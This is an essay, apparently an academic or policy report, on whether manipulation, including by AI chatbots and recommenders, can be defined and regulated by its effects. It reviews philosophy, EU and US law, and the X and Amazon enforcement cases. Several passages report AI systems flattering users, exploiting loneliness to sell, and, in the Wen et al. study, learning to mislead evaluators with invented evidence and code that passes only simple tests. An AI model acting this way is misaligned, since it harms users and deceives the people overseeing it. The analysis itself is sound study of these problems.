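Suppose a furniture retailer wants a chatbot to sell a £2,000 reclining chair. It tells the chatbot to make only true statements, mention only the chair's strengths and say nothing about cheaper chairs. It also tells the chatbot to keep lonely customers company, because they buy more when they feel someone is listening. A recently widowed man in the EU spends an evening talking to the chatbot and buys the chair.

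Nothing in this case is subliminal under the AI Act. The persuasion could be deceptive if the true statements added up to a false impression, but the stronger argument is that deliberately exploiting loneliness is manipulative. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under the Commission's guidelines, loneliness falls outside that ban because anyone may experience it, but exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a). An authority would still have to show that the man would not otherwise have bought the chair and that he suffered significant harm. He probably wasn't significantly harmed if he can afford the chair and likes it, but he may have been if it took the last of his savings.

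OpenAI's usage policies look stricter because they prohibit exploiting a person's vulnerability whether or not that person ends up worse off. Anthropic's policy probably applies only if the sale counts as predatory. Either company has to notice a violation before it can enforce its policy, and the best evidence it will get is the retailer's instruction about lonely customers.

OpenAI's Model Spec clearly permits part of the request. One of its examples allows a shop to steer customers towards its own products, and the rule against pushing paid upgrades does not protect the widower, since the money goes to a furniture company. The model has only the red line on manipulation and the new values of human agency and care to guide it on whether to use his loneliness. Mowshowitz complained that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.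 This case is difficult because being kind to a lonely man is normally good.

Claude's constitution gives the clearest answer. It would allow Claude to sell the chair without mentioning competitors, but not to exploit the man's emotions against his interests, and it would require Claude to correct a false impression it had deliberately created. The disclosure test also counts against exploiting his emotions, because a decent salesman would not be comfortable saying, "I'm asking about your evenings because people who live alone buy more when I do." Google DeepMind's framework does not apply to the sale, since selling one chair falls far short of severe harm.

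So none of these texts forbids an accurate sales pitch just for being one-sided. Those that cover individual conversations apply, if at all, because the pitch uses loneliness, and they apply most clearly when the retailer has put its plan in writing.

A more capable retailer could ask the model only for honest, friendly replies, have it produce a dozen at each turn, and use separate software to send whichever one is most likely to lead to a sale, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did with political arguments. The software might detect, without being told to look for it, that lonely people buy more after a long chat. Every reply would comply with the Model Spec and the constitution, and the model would have nothing uncomfortable to disclose, because it would have no information about why the software chose that reply. The usage policies would still apply in principle, but OpenAI or Anthropic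 would see no suspicious instruction. Of these texts, only the AI Act clearly covers a manipulative effect that nobody planned, and only when the harm is significant.

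## Can manipulation be defined by its effects instead of its methods?

A rule that defined manipulation by its effect on the customer would cover the retailer whose software picks the honest reply most likely to lead to a sale, and the retailer could not avoid the rule by switching techniques. But honest persuasion also has effects. Most philosophers who have tried to define manipulation have focused instead on how the influence works or what the persuader intends.

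### Philosophical accounts of manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) begins with ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging, and making someone doubt her own judgement. A good definition would explain what these tactics have in common.

One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning, if they work as well as people imagine, which they probably don't. A legislator could easily list those methods, but the list would include none of the ten everyday tactics, because a person who gives in to guilt or nagging still thinks about what to do. If "bypassing reason" means any non-rational influence, it covers too much, including dressing smartly for an interview and showing people graphic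 films about texting while driving. Changing the definition to "bypassing or impairing reason" would include the everyday tactics, but then someone has to say what counts as impairment.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that it exploits weaknesses in how the target makes decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes manipulation as influence without a person's full awareness or understanding, but notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence. No list of techniques can capture hidden influence, because a message's influence may be obvious to one person and not to another. A law can, however, list facts that persuaders must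 disclose, such as who paid for an advertisement.

*(Online) Manipulation*, by Klenk, objects to the hidden-influence view because some manipulation is done openly. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Mike wants his daughter Janice to cancel a trip to New York, so he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. Klenk also points out an odd consequence of the view. If a customer sees through a salesman's flattery, then on that view he has not manipulated her, so whether his flattery counts as manipulation depends on how alert she is.

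Exposing an influence doesn't always weaken it, either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot took the user's side on a personal issue. Warning labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The interface that Smith and colleagues tested did more, but it revealed the model's specific tactics and incentives.

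Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as the attempt to put someone into a faulty state of belief, desire, emotion or attention. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. A countdown clock that restarts creates a false belief about the deadline. A notice that ten other people are viewing a product may be true, but if the warehouse is full, it draws attention to something irrelevant.

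Noggle's account can't be written as a list either, because guilt may be appropriate for someone who has broken a promise but not for someone cancelling a subscription. Noggle judged what is appropriate by the persuader's own standard, while others prefer an objective one. If Janice's guilt is in fact excessive but Mike sincerely believes she ought to feel it, he is manipulating her only by the objective standard. The account also has difficulty with nagging, which can wear people down without giving them a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement, but it is not clear that all pressure works by inducing a mistake.

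Klenk defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do, think or feel something by a method chosen without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness but now calls it indifference because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, "carelessness" suggested laziness, and manipulators often plan with great care. The definition fits A/B testing well, since a firm that keeps whichever page sells more is not checking whether the page gave anyone a reason to buy. No list of techniques could express it, because a persuader can choose any technique, including a true statement, with or without such indifference. The definition is also morally neutral and very broad. Parents manipulate small children all the time under this definition, so a legal ban would need a further condition.

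Some philosophers doubt that any definition will fit every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary, only clearer and less clear examples. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks lawmakers can manage with an approximate definition that picks out the kinds of manipulation worth regulating. That seems right for writing rules, which need to settle most cases, not all.

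### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

AI researchers have tried to make these ideas measurable. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses incentive, intent, covertness and harm to analyse manipulation that a system's designers did not intend.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking for a path from the system's action, through a person's mental state, to the reward. A recommender rewarded for engagement may have such a path, because users with more predictable tastes can be easier to keep engaged. But a system may never learn to act on its incentive, and a language model may copy manipulative behaviour from its training data without having any incentive.

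They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Requiring intent excludes a harmful message that a system tried once at random. However, researchers have not agreed on how to detect such planning or how much of it is enough to count as intent.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. When a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. Janice is hard to classify, since she knows what Mike is doing and nobody is forcing her. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

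Of the four, only harm is an effect. Under the cited definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. Applying this definition requires estimating what would have happened otherwise and judging which outcome is better. People can often agree about this when someone has lost money, but they will not agree when a recommender has moved someone's politics left or right.

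Another approach is to remove the incentive to change people, which avoids having to judge the change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call things such as a person's political beliefs "delicate" if it is hard to say what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately steering them. In training, they calculate the reward as if those beliefs had developed under a default action, so the system gains nothing by changing them. The system may still change them by accident, so the method is safe only where accidental changes rarely do harm. It also helps little with a system meant to win votes, because its operator wants it to change beliefs.

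### A formula for induced preference change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to measure how far a recommender has changed what its users want. It compares users' preferences after exposure to the system with the preferences they would have had in a comparison case. In slightly simplified notation:

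D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ ]

- t is a step in time, such as one visit to the site, and Σₜ adds up the results over all the steps.
- xₜ is the item that the user chose at step t from those the recommender offered, written as a list of numbers that describe its features.
- uₜ is the user's preferences at step t with the recommender in use, written as a weight for each feature.
- vₜ is the preferences the same user would have had at step t in the comparison case.
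- xₜ·uₜ is the value of the item to the user, found by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. xₜ·vₜ is the value the same item would have had under the other preferences.
- E is the average over chance, since neither people's choices nor the recommender's offers are fully predictable.

Suppose a user would have valued an angry political video at 2 without the recommender, but values it at 8 after a month of using the recommender. Watching the video adds 6 to D. A gardening video she would have liked equally either way adds nothing. A high total means that users are enjoying things they would not otherwise have wanted, whereas ordinary engagement figures would measure only the enjoyment.

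Carroll and colleagues tried two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, which roughly approximates having no recommender. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement. Its D, calculated from their results, was 7.57 against initial preferences and 8.58 against the random recommender. A recommender that pursued only immediate engagement had a D of about 3.7 against both. When they trained the long-term recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences, its D fell to −0.93 and 0.71 respectively, and engagement fell by 30%.

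The negative figure means users would have valued the items slightly more under their initial preferences. A weakness of the measure is that increases and decreases can cancel out, so a recommender that made users like one topic more and another less could score close to zero.

All the users were simulated, so the researchers knew their true preferences. With real users, a model trained on past choices would have to estimate them. When the researchers tested such a model, it correctly ranked the penalized recommender as safer, but its estimates of D for the unpenalized recommender were 4.30 and 3.53, roughly half the true values. For beliefs and votes, a randomized experiment can make the comparison directly by using a control group, as the studies of political chatbots did. It can measure the average effect on the whole group, but it cannot identify which people would have voted differently.

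### Four cases

Four invented cases show where the definitions disagree. In the first, a pensioner wants to stop donating to a charity, and its chatbot tells her that she is abandoning a sick child. She stops donating anyway. In the second, a doctor truthfully tells a smoker what smoking is doing to his lungs, which frightens him into quitting. In the third, a brochure for a holiday flat accurately describes the sea view and the low price but omits the steep annual charges, and a couple buy the flat and can't afford to keep it. In the fourth, an AI system gives a voter a dozen accurate facts, all favouring one candidate, and she changes her vote.

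The table applies four definitions of manipulation. Two are based on methods. The first is a list of the eight cues from Google DeepMind's study, which include appeals to guilt and fear, and the second is Noggle's broader test, applied by an objective standard. The third definition is based on outcomes and says that manipulation changes someone's decision and leaves her worse off. The fourth is Klenk's, which is based on intent.

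| Case | Method: list of cues | Method: faulty mental states | Outcome: changed decision and worse off | Intent: indifferent to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt appeal that fails | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if chosen only because it keeps donors |
| Doctor's frightening warning | Yes, if all appeals to fear count | No, the fear fits the danger | No, he is better off | No, if chosen to show him the danger |
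| Selective brochure | No | Yes, if buyers get a false picture of the cost | Yes | Yes, if chosen only because it sells |
| AI and one-sided facts | No | Disputed | No agreed answer | Yes, if chosen only for their effect |

The list does worst because it prohibits the doctor's warning and permits the brochure, roughly the reverse of what most people would want. A drafter could exempt truthful health warnings and add misleading omissions to the list, but a seller could then disclose the annual charges and leave out the noise from the nightclub downstairs. To cover that as well, the drafter would have to forbid leaving out anything important to the buyer, which is a general principle rather than a named technique.

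Klenk's definition matches ordinary judgement best, but under it, whether someone was manipulated depends on why the persuader chose the method. The doctor would have manipulated the patient if he had chosen the same words only because they frighten people most effectively. If the brochure's designer had simply run out of space, nobody would have manipulated the couple, even though they would have lost just as much money.

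Intent is even harder to establish when the persuader is software. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to an AI system based on its designers' intent, the product's purpose, the user's intent, or the foreseeable effects. The last option resembles negligence and largely turns a test of intent into a test of effects. Some legislators have already dropped the intent requirement in another field. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States but not in Britain.

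The outcome-based definition gives sensible results for the doctor and the brochure, where it is fairly clear who is better or worse off. It cannot be applied to the voter unless someone decides which candidate would have been better for her, and no government should make that decision. An alternative test is whether she now has a less accurate picture of the candidates. That is easier to judge fairly, but it amounts to Noggle's test of faulty beliefs, applied to the result instead of the attempt.

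### Honest persuasion also changes people

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence as any difference between how a person's preferences develop with a system and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. This works as a definition of influence, but as a definition of manipulation it would count a mathematics tutor as manipulative for making its pupils enjoy algebra. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues (2023) reply that a tutoring system would be useless if it did not try to change its pupils' beliefs.

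Experiments have the same problem. Akbulut and colleagues called their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of belief or behaviour, whether manipulative cues or ordinary arguments caused it. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective, but they measure it by how much beliefs change. This is reasonable in their experiment because they gave the model a harmful objective. An investigator who found the same change in a chatbot's ordinary users could not tell whether the chatbot had manipulated or informed them.

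Requiring harm would exclude the tutor and the doctor, but it would also exclude anyone who manipulates people for those people's own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, think that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target. A better reply is to ask what the couple would have done with a fair brochure that listed the annual charges, rather than with no brochure at all. If they would still have bought the flat, the omission made no difference to their decision. If not, the difference between the two decisions shows the effect of the omission, separate from the effect of the honest information. For the tutor there is no difference, because honest teaching is already the comparison case.

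### The comparison is disputed

People can disagree about what a fair brochure contains, and a baseline is even harder to define for a recommender. Carroll and colleagues question what its absence would mean, since users might get random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommendations, or no platform at all. The changes that would have happened without the system are also not always good. If users would have become more extreme without it, a recommender that kept them moderate would appear to have shifted their preferences a great deal.

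The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. In the DeepMind study's health experiments, the model with a hidden goal but no instruction to use manipulative cues strengthened beliefs in fewer people than the control group's cards did, and those cards were themselves one-sided. The model might have shown a large positive effect if it had been compared with a group that received no information.

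Regulators can reduce the problem by choosing more than one comparison before they see the results. In the recommender simulation, the system trained for long-term engagement had the highest D against both initial preferences and the random recommender, so that conclusion held under either comparison. If the result changes with the comparison, as it might in the health experiments, regulators have good reason not to punish anyone based on it. Abandoning outcome-based definitions would not end such disputes, because harm and causation in general depend on what would have happened otherwise. Even the EU's AI Act, which also considers methods, depends on such a comparison.

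### Later approval may be a product of the influence

Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of a change is an unreliable test for manipulation, because the manipulation may have produced their approval. In an example from a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. But the assistant has learned in training to maximize her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than encouraging good habits would. Alice ends up eating badly but content, and she approves of the assistant, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

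In another example, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 before he believes them and at +100 afterwards. A system judged by Bob's final opinion scores best by converting him at once. If it is judged by his opinion at each moment, the gains from converting him outweigh the initial loss from the third step onward. The researchers compare the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them, to judging by the final opinion.

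People's ratings of a system also don't reliably show that it has influenced them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalizing an AI adviser's replies to users' circumstances raised the rate at which they reconsidered their decisions from 35.0% to 59.2%. Users reported feeling more influenced, but their other ratings of the AI did not detectably change, so a company that monitored only satisfaction would have missed the effect.

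Relying on the earlier self alone doesn't work either, because people can be wrong about what they will want. Another example in the 2024 paper, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he turns out to hate.

The strongest protection Carroll and colleagues propose is "unambiguous desirability". It allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person, before and after any change, would rate the result at least as highly as having the system do nothing. This protects Bob, because his original self objects. But it also forbids useful influence if even one version objects. The doctor's warning fails the test if the smoker would have preferred to go on smoking without being frightened.

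*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing. It would instead allow influence that stays within several limits at once. For example, a system should not set people's immediate wants against their deeper values, and people should endorse what happened when they look back on it. The second limit has the same weakness as Alice's approval, so the others would have to provide most of the protection.

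A more modest and practical idea in the 2023 paper is to ask people before and after. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how their habits have changed. Alice's two answers would conflict. That would give an investigator somewhere to start, but it would not prove manipulation, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

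### Failed attempts can still wrong someone

The pensioner kept to her decision, so under the outcome-based definition the charity did nothing wrong. Klenk's objection to the hidden-influence view applies here too, because the verdict depends on her resistance, not on the charity's behaviour. A firm could use the same tactic on everyone and be held responsible only for the people who gave in.

Defining manipulation by its likely effect instead of its actual effect answers most of this objection. If the chatbot sends its message to 100,000 donors and 3,000 of them keep paying against their own interests, sending it is harmful on average, and the charity is responsible for the whole practice, including the failed attempt on the pensioner. Similarly, drivers break drink-driving laws whether or not they hit anyone.

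Defining manipulation by its effects requires finding out how often a message works, which usually means trying it on people. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests before a model's release should therefore also measure the manipulative process, because developers can reliably observe the model's behaviour at that stage, even though that behaviour proved an unreliable guide to the model's effects.

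Even the definition based on likely effects would permit an attempt that never works on anyone. Akbulut and colleagues would still call such an attempt a process harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sophie Gibert argues instead that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it violates some other right. On that view, if the attempt is a lie or a threat, a rule against lies or threats can cover it, so the definition of manipulation does not have to.

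## Do rules about effects work better in practice?

Regulators already apply effect-based rules, although philosophers still disagree about whether effects can define manipulation. European consumer law has had one since 2005, and American law has a related test based on what an advertisement leads people to believe. Both cover techniques that nobody has listed. But applying them requires deciding what people would have thought or done without the practice, which has proved slow and open to dispute.

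### The changed-decision test

Under the European test, a practice has a forbidden effect if it makes, or is likely to make, the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The average consumer is normally a reasonably attentive and cautious person, but if the trader targets a particular group, she is an average member of that group. The authority compares what she would probably do with and without the practice. Courts interpret "decision" broadly, so it need not be a purchase. European law usually also requires some fault in the trader's conduct, which keeps the test from banning every effective advertisement.

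For the shop with the full warehouse, the authority would ask whether the viewer notice is likely to make a typical shopper buy at once instead of comparing prices elsewhere. The directive that contains this test describes it as "not a statistical test", and courts may judge for themselves how people typically react, without a survey.

That makes the test easy to apply, but the authority is often predicting an effect instead of measuring one. Common sense can be wrong about persuasion. The 2023 research on time-limited offers suggests that deadlines may do little online, but most officials would probably predict that a false deadline makes shoppers buy. A rule about effects can therefore target the wrong practices, just as a list can, if the people applying it share the assumptions of those who would have drafted the list.

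### The overall impression

American deception law focuses on what people come to believe. Luguri and Strahilevitz explain in a 2019 draft of their article that the FTC treats a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that most people would be misled, since a "significant minority" is enough. It judges the net impression, so a company cannot give a false impression in large type and correct it in small print.

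Literal truth is no defence under this test, as the payday lender Scott Tucker found. His loan documents disclosed a finance charge of, for example, 30%, which was correct for borrowers who repaid at the first opportunity. To do that, they had to give notice at least three business days before the loan was due, a condition explained in dense text below the disclosure. Otherwise the loan renewed automatically, with a new charge each time, and a typical borrower could end up paying more than twice as much. Tucker argued that the disclosures were "technically correct", but in 2018 a federal appeals court held that the law requires more than technical accuracy and upheld an award of $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 2021 because the FTC had used a power that did not allow it to claim money, but the Court left the finding of deception alone.

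The appeals court reached its conclusion by reading the documents, without experimental data. Another court did the same in 2016 with weight-loss advertisements that imitated news articles, with invented reporters and customer comments. In 2018, private claimants lost a case against Trilegiant, a company that enrolled online shoppers in discount clubs. They said they had joined without realizing it, but their expert had no data showing that the enrolment pages confused people. Judges seem to infer an effect when the trick is obvious but want evidence when it is subtle, which is also when evidence is hardest to get.

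The test also barely covers pressure that creates no false impression, such as nagging. The FTC would have to call that unfair instead of deceptive. Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* notes that such designs are harder to prosecute, and quotes Strahilevitz saying that "unfair" has a lot of "wiggle room".

### A numerical threshold

Luguri and Strahilevitz randomly assigned people to one of three offers for the data-protection plan. The neutral version let people accept or decline. The mild version labelled acceptance as "recommended", offered choices such as "Not now" instead of a plain refusal, and added a screen for people who did not accept at once. The aggressive version also made people who refused sit through information about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded question. Acceptance rates were 11% for the neutral version, 26% for the mild version and 42%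 for the aggressive version.

Strahilevitz and Luguri proposed that courts presume a design unlawful if it more than doubles acceptance compared with a neutral version. They chose doubling to match the "more likely than not" standard of proof in civil cases. If 11 people in 100 accept the neutral offer and 26 in 100 accept the mildly manipulative one, about 15 of those 26 accepted because of the design, so a person picked at random from the 26 more likely than not accepted for that reason. This assumes that the design did not put off anyone who would have accepted the neutral offer. If it did, the number who accepted because of the design is even higher.

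The table applies the proposal to their results and to two other cases. The third row is their own example, and the fourth is invented.

| Accept neutral version | Accept tested version | Multiple | Extra acceptances per 100 people | Share of acceptances due to design | Presumed unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 26% | 2.4 | 15 | 58% | Yes |
| 11% | 42% | 3.8 | 31 | 74% | Yes |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 | 33% | No |
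| 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 60% | Yes |

The third design changes more people's decisions than the first but does not trigger the presumption, because the product was already popular. If half of all customers would buy anyway, no design can more than double sales, so the threshold offers no protection. Luguri and Strahilevitz recognize this problem and suggest a supplementary test for such cases, based on the company's intentions, the harm to vulnerable groups, the costs and benefits, and signs of regret, such as customers who never use what they bought. That would catch more manipulation, but it would lack the certainty that makes a numerical threshold attractive.

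An average can also hide who is affected. Education made no difference to acceptance in the neutral version, but in the mild version people with less education were more likely to accept, even after the researchers controlled for income.

Honest changes can also double sales, as may easily happen when a shop translates its checkout page into its customers' language. Luguri and Strahilevitz doubt that their rule would catch too much, "as long as dark patterns are defined appropriately". But someone has to decide which designs count as dark patterns before the threshold applies, which brings back part of the drafting problem that a rule about effects was supposed to avoid.

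A firm that tests its pages constantly could also aim just below the limit. On the experiment's figures, it could raise acceptance from 11% to 21% and keep two thirds of the mild design's gain. If the authority compared each new page with the previous one, two redesigns that each multiplied acceptance by 1.9 would together multiply it by 3.6, and neither would exceed the limit.

Comparing every design with the same neutral version would prevent that, but companies and regulators would argue about what is neutral. Luguri and Strahilevitz think that a plain choice between "accept" and "decline", in the same font, size and colour, should be uncontroversial. They expect more disagreement over graphics and the number of options, and warn of "hack social scientists" who would manipulate the baseline to get the answer they wanted. Busch and Fletcher say in *Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024)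 that no design is perfectly neutral, because even the simplest page has to put something in the most prominent place.

### X and the blue checkmark

Twitter introduced a blue checkmark in 2009 to show that it had confirmed an account holder's identity. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, it began giving the mark to anyone who paid $7.99 a month. Accounts impersonating politicians and companies appeared at once, and Twitter paused the scheme after two days. It resumed the scheme in December with some extra checks, but the mark looked the same and clicking it still displayed the words "This account is verified".

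Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This rule covered the sale of a checkmark that used to be free and hard to get, which no drafter of a blacklist in 2021 would have thought to forbid. The European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). According to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*, €45 million of this was for the checkmark. The rest was for an inadequate archive of advertisements and for obstructing researchers' access to data.

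The finding on the checkmark drew on only one measurement of users' beliefs, an academic survey in which more than half of respondents wrongly thought the mark still required proof of identity. X objected that three students and their supervisor had written the study, that the sample was small and American, and that they had carried it out before the Act applied to X. The European Commission answered that the study had since passed peer review and was only one of many pieces of evidence.

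Most of the other evidence concerned what X did rather than how users reacted. The Commission calculated that X's staff spent, on average, at most 53 to 79 seconds on each application. It also found that users had to click three times from the main feed to reach the explanation of what the mark now meant. A former employee confirmed that staff had warned of confusion before the launch, and X admitted in its own risk assessment that some users might mistakenly think it had verified a subscriber's identity. X had done no research or A/B testing on how users understood the mark.

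X complained that the Commission had not tested the average European user either. The Commission replied that requiring consumer tests in every case would be disproportionate when the infringement was straightforward, and that calling unverified accounts "verified" was obviously deceptive. That is persuasive for this case, but the Commission had to prove little about effects because it could infer them from a false label. An endless feed has no comparable false label, and Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, points out that proving the addictive features of TikTok's feed may require investigative tools that the Commission did not use against X.

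Germany's regulator and the Commission formed different views of the design's likely effect. The regulator had told the Commission early on that X's help pages explained the mark openly, and that press coverage should have made people somewhat aware of the change. The Commission thought this insufficient, partly because the coverage was mostly in English and X's users in the EU may speak any of 24 official languages.

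X also argued that Article 25 was too vague. The Act does not define deception or manipulation, and the Commission had issued no guidelines on how to apply the article. X said the Commission "would put at risk virtually every online interface implemented by every platform" if it treated a user's judgement about whether an account is genuine as a "decision". The Commission replied that the law allows but does not require it to issue guidelines, and that writing them first would have delayed enforcement. It added that the article does not cover minor design details, but that knowing who is speaking matters a great deal on a service that promotes itself as a source of news.

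X hardly needed guidelines to know that it was misleading to call an account "verified" when it had not verified it. The complaint about vagueness would be stronger from a company whose design contained no falsehood, because that company would have to guess how much influence is too much.

The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023, sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024, and reached its decision nearly two years after it began. By then X had been selling the mark for three years.

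### Amazon Prime

Amazon's case began earlier and took longer. The FTC started investigating the Prime subscription in 2021 and sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled people without their informed consent and deliberately made cancelling difficult. According to the complaint, customers who tried to cancel online had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon called this process "Iliad" internally, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Amazon simplified the process shortly before the FTC sued.

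Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days after the trial started, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to customers. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime.

Unlike X, Amazon had studied how its customers behaved, and the FTC could use the findings. The complaint alleged that employees had told senior managers that people were subscribing by mistake, and that managers slowed or rejected clearer designs because these reduced subscriptions. A company's own experiment with two designs is close to ideal evidence for a changed-decision test, since it compares what similar customers did with and without the practice.

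But the FTC did not need this evidence for every charge. Much of its case relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, whose rules are mostly about procedure. Companies must disclose the terms of a subscription before taking payment details, get informed consent, and offer a simple way to stop the charges. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the disclosure rule by taking some customers' payment details before disclosing the terms. That ruling did not depend on whether the order of the screens had changed anyone's mind.

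Amazon had argued that the statute gave no fair notice of what counted as "simple" or "clear and conspicuous". The judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground in 2024. The settlement then supplied some of the missing detail, at least for Amazon, by requiring a clear button for declining, which an inspector can check for.

The refunds relied on a rough measure of effect. Amazon had to automatically pay up to $51 to people who had signed up through certain pages and had used no more than three Prime benefits in any year. Hardly using a subscription suggests that the customer never meant to buy it, much like the signs of regret that Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed considering. The measure is rough because some people forget to use things they wanted, and others use a subscription they bought by accident. The sign-ups went back to June 2019, so some customers waited more than six years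 for their money.

The two cases give companies a reason not to test their designs. Amazon's tests produced evidence against it, while X tested nothing and could complain that nobody had measured the effect. X also warned that companies would write less in their risk assessments if the European Commission used those assessments against them. The Commission answered that ignoring the assessments would reduce them to a formality. Both concerns are reasonable, and companies will have less reason to avoid testing if the law requires it. Busch and Fletcher recommend that regulators encourage behavioural testing, require it in some circumstances, and have access to the results. Amazon and TikTok were among the supporters of their project, but the two researchers alone are responsible for its conclusions.

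### Optimizing the measure

A company that knows how a regulator measures effects can manipulate the measurement. If complaints count against it, it can hide the complaint form. If the regulator surveys customers, the company can make them feel satisfied without treating them any better. AI developers have run into this problem even without a regulator, because they train models on measures of how people respond.

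OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results.

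Those numbers measured a real effect on people, their approval. A rule that judged chatbots by user approval would have passed the update and perhaps rewarded it. The testers who noticed the problem were looking at how the model talked. OpenAI could correct the mistake within days because the flattery was so crude that users publicly mocked it, and a subtler version might have lasted much longer.

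*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already shown in an experiment that human approval can rise without answers becoming more accurate. The researchers trained models of the time to earn human approval for answers to questions about long passages and for solutions to programming problems. People then had a few minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

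Without being told to mislead, the models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selected evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. A regulator who asked consumers whether a chatbot's answers were accurate would be using much the same measure, and a developer who trained on it would score well by making answers more convincing rather than more accurate. Checking the answers against an independent source would expose the problem, but that requires questions with known answers, which are common in programming but rare in advice about a career or a marriage.

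The choice of measure can unintentionally hide an effect, as users' ratings of a personalized AI adviser did in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026). Measuring late can also hide an effect. In the 2026 experiments with elite debaters, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later. A regulator who measured then would find little of it, even if an election had taken place while the effect was strong. Neither study involved a company gaming a regulator's test, but a company that knew these results could choose a measure that made its product look harmless.

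### Baselines, data and time

Under a rule about effects, a persuader gains nothing by replacing one technique with another that works equally well. Such rules can also cover effects that nobody intended. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, notes that the complicated process of developing an app can accidentally produce a manipulative interface. A list of banned techniques would miss such an interface if it took an unfamiliar form.

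However, the authority needs a baseline, and even a good one may not show whether a practice is harmful overall. Busch and Fletcher give the example of phones sold with apps already installed. Many buyers value the convenience, but some end up with worse apps than they would have chosen, and rival developers lose customers. Busch and Fletcher say that weighing these effects can be "near-impossible" because it is far from obvious how much each group should count. They observe that policymakers usually concentrate on the harm to one group unless the benefits to others are clear and strong.

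The authority also needs data that the persuader usually controls. X was fined partly for withholding such data from independent researchers. According to Fabbri, X approved no applications under the Act's access rules before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of them by May 2024.

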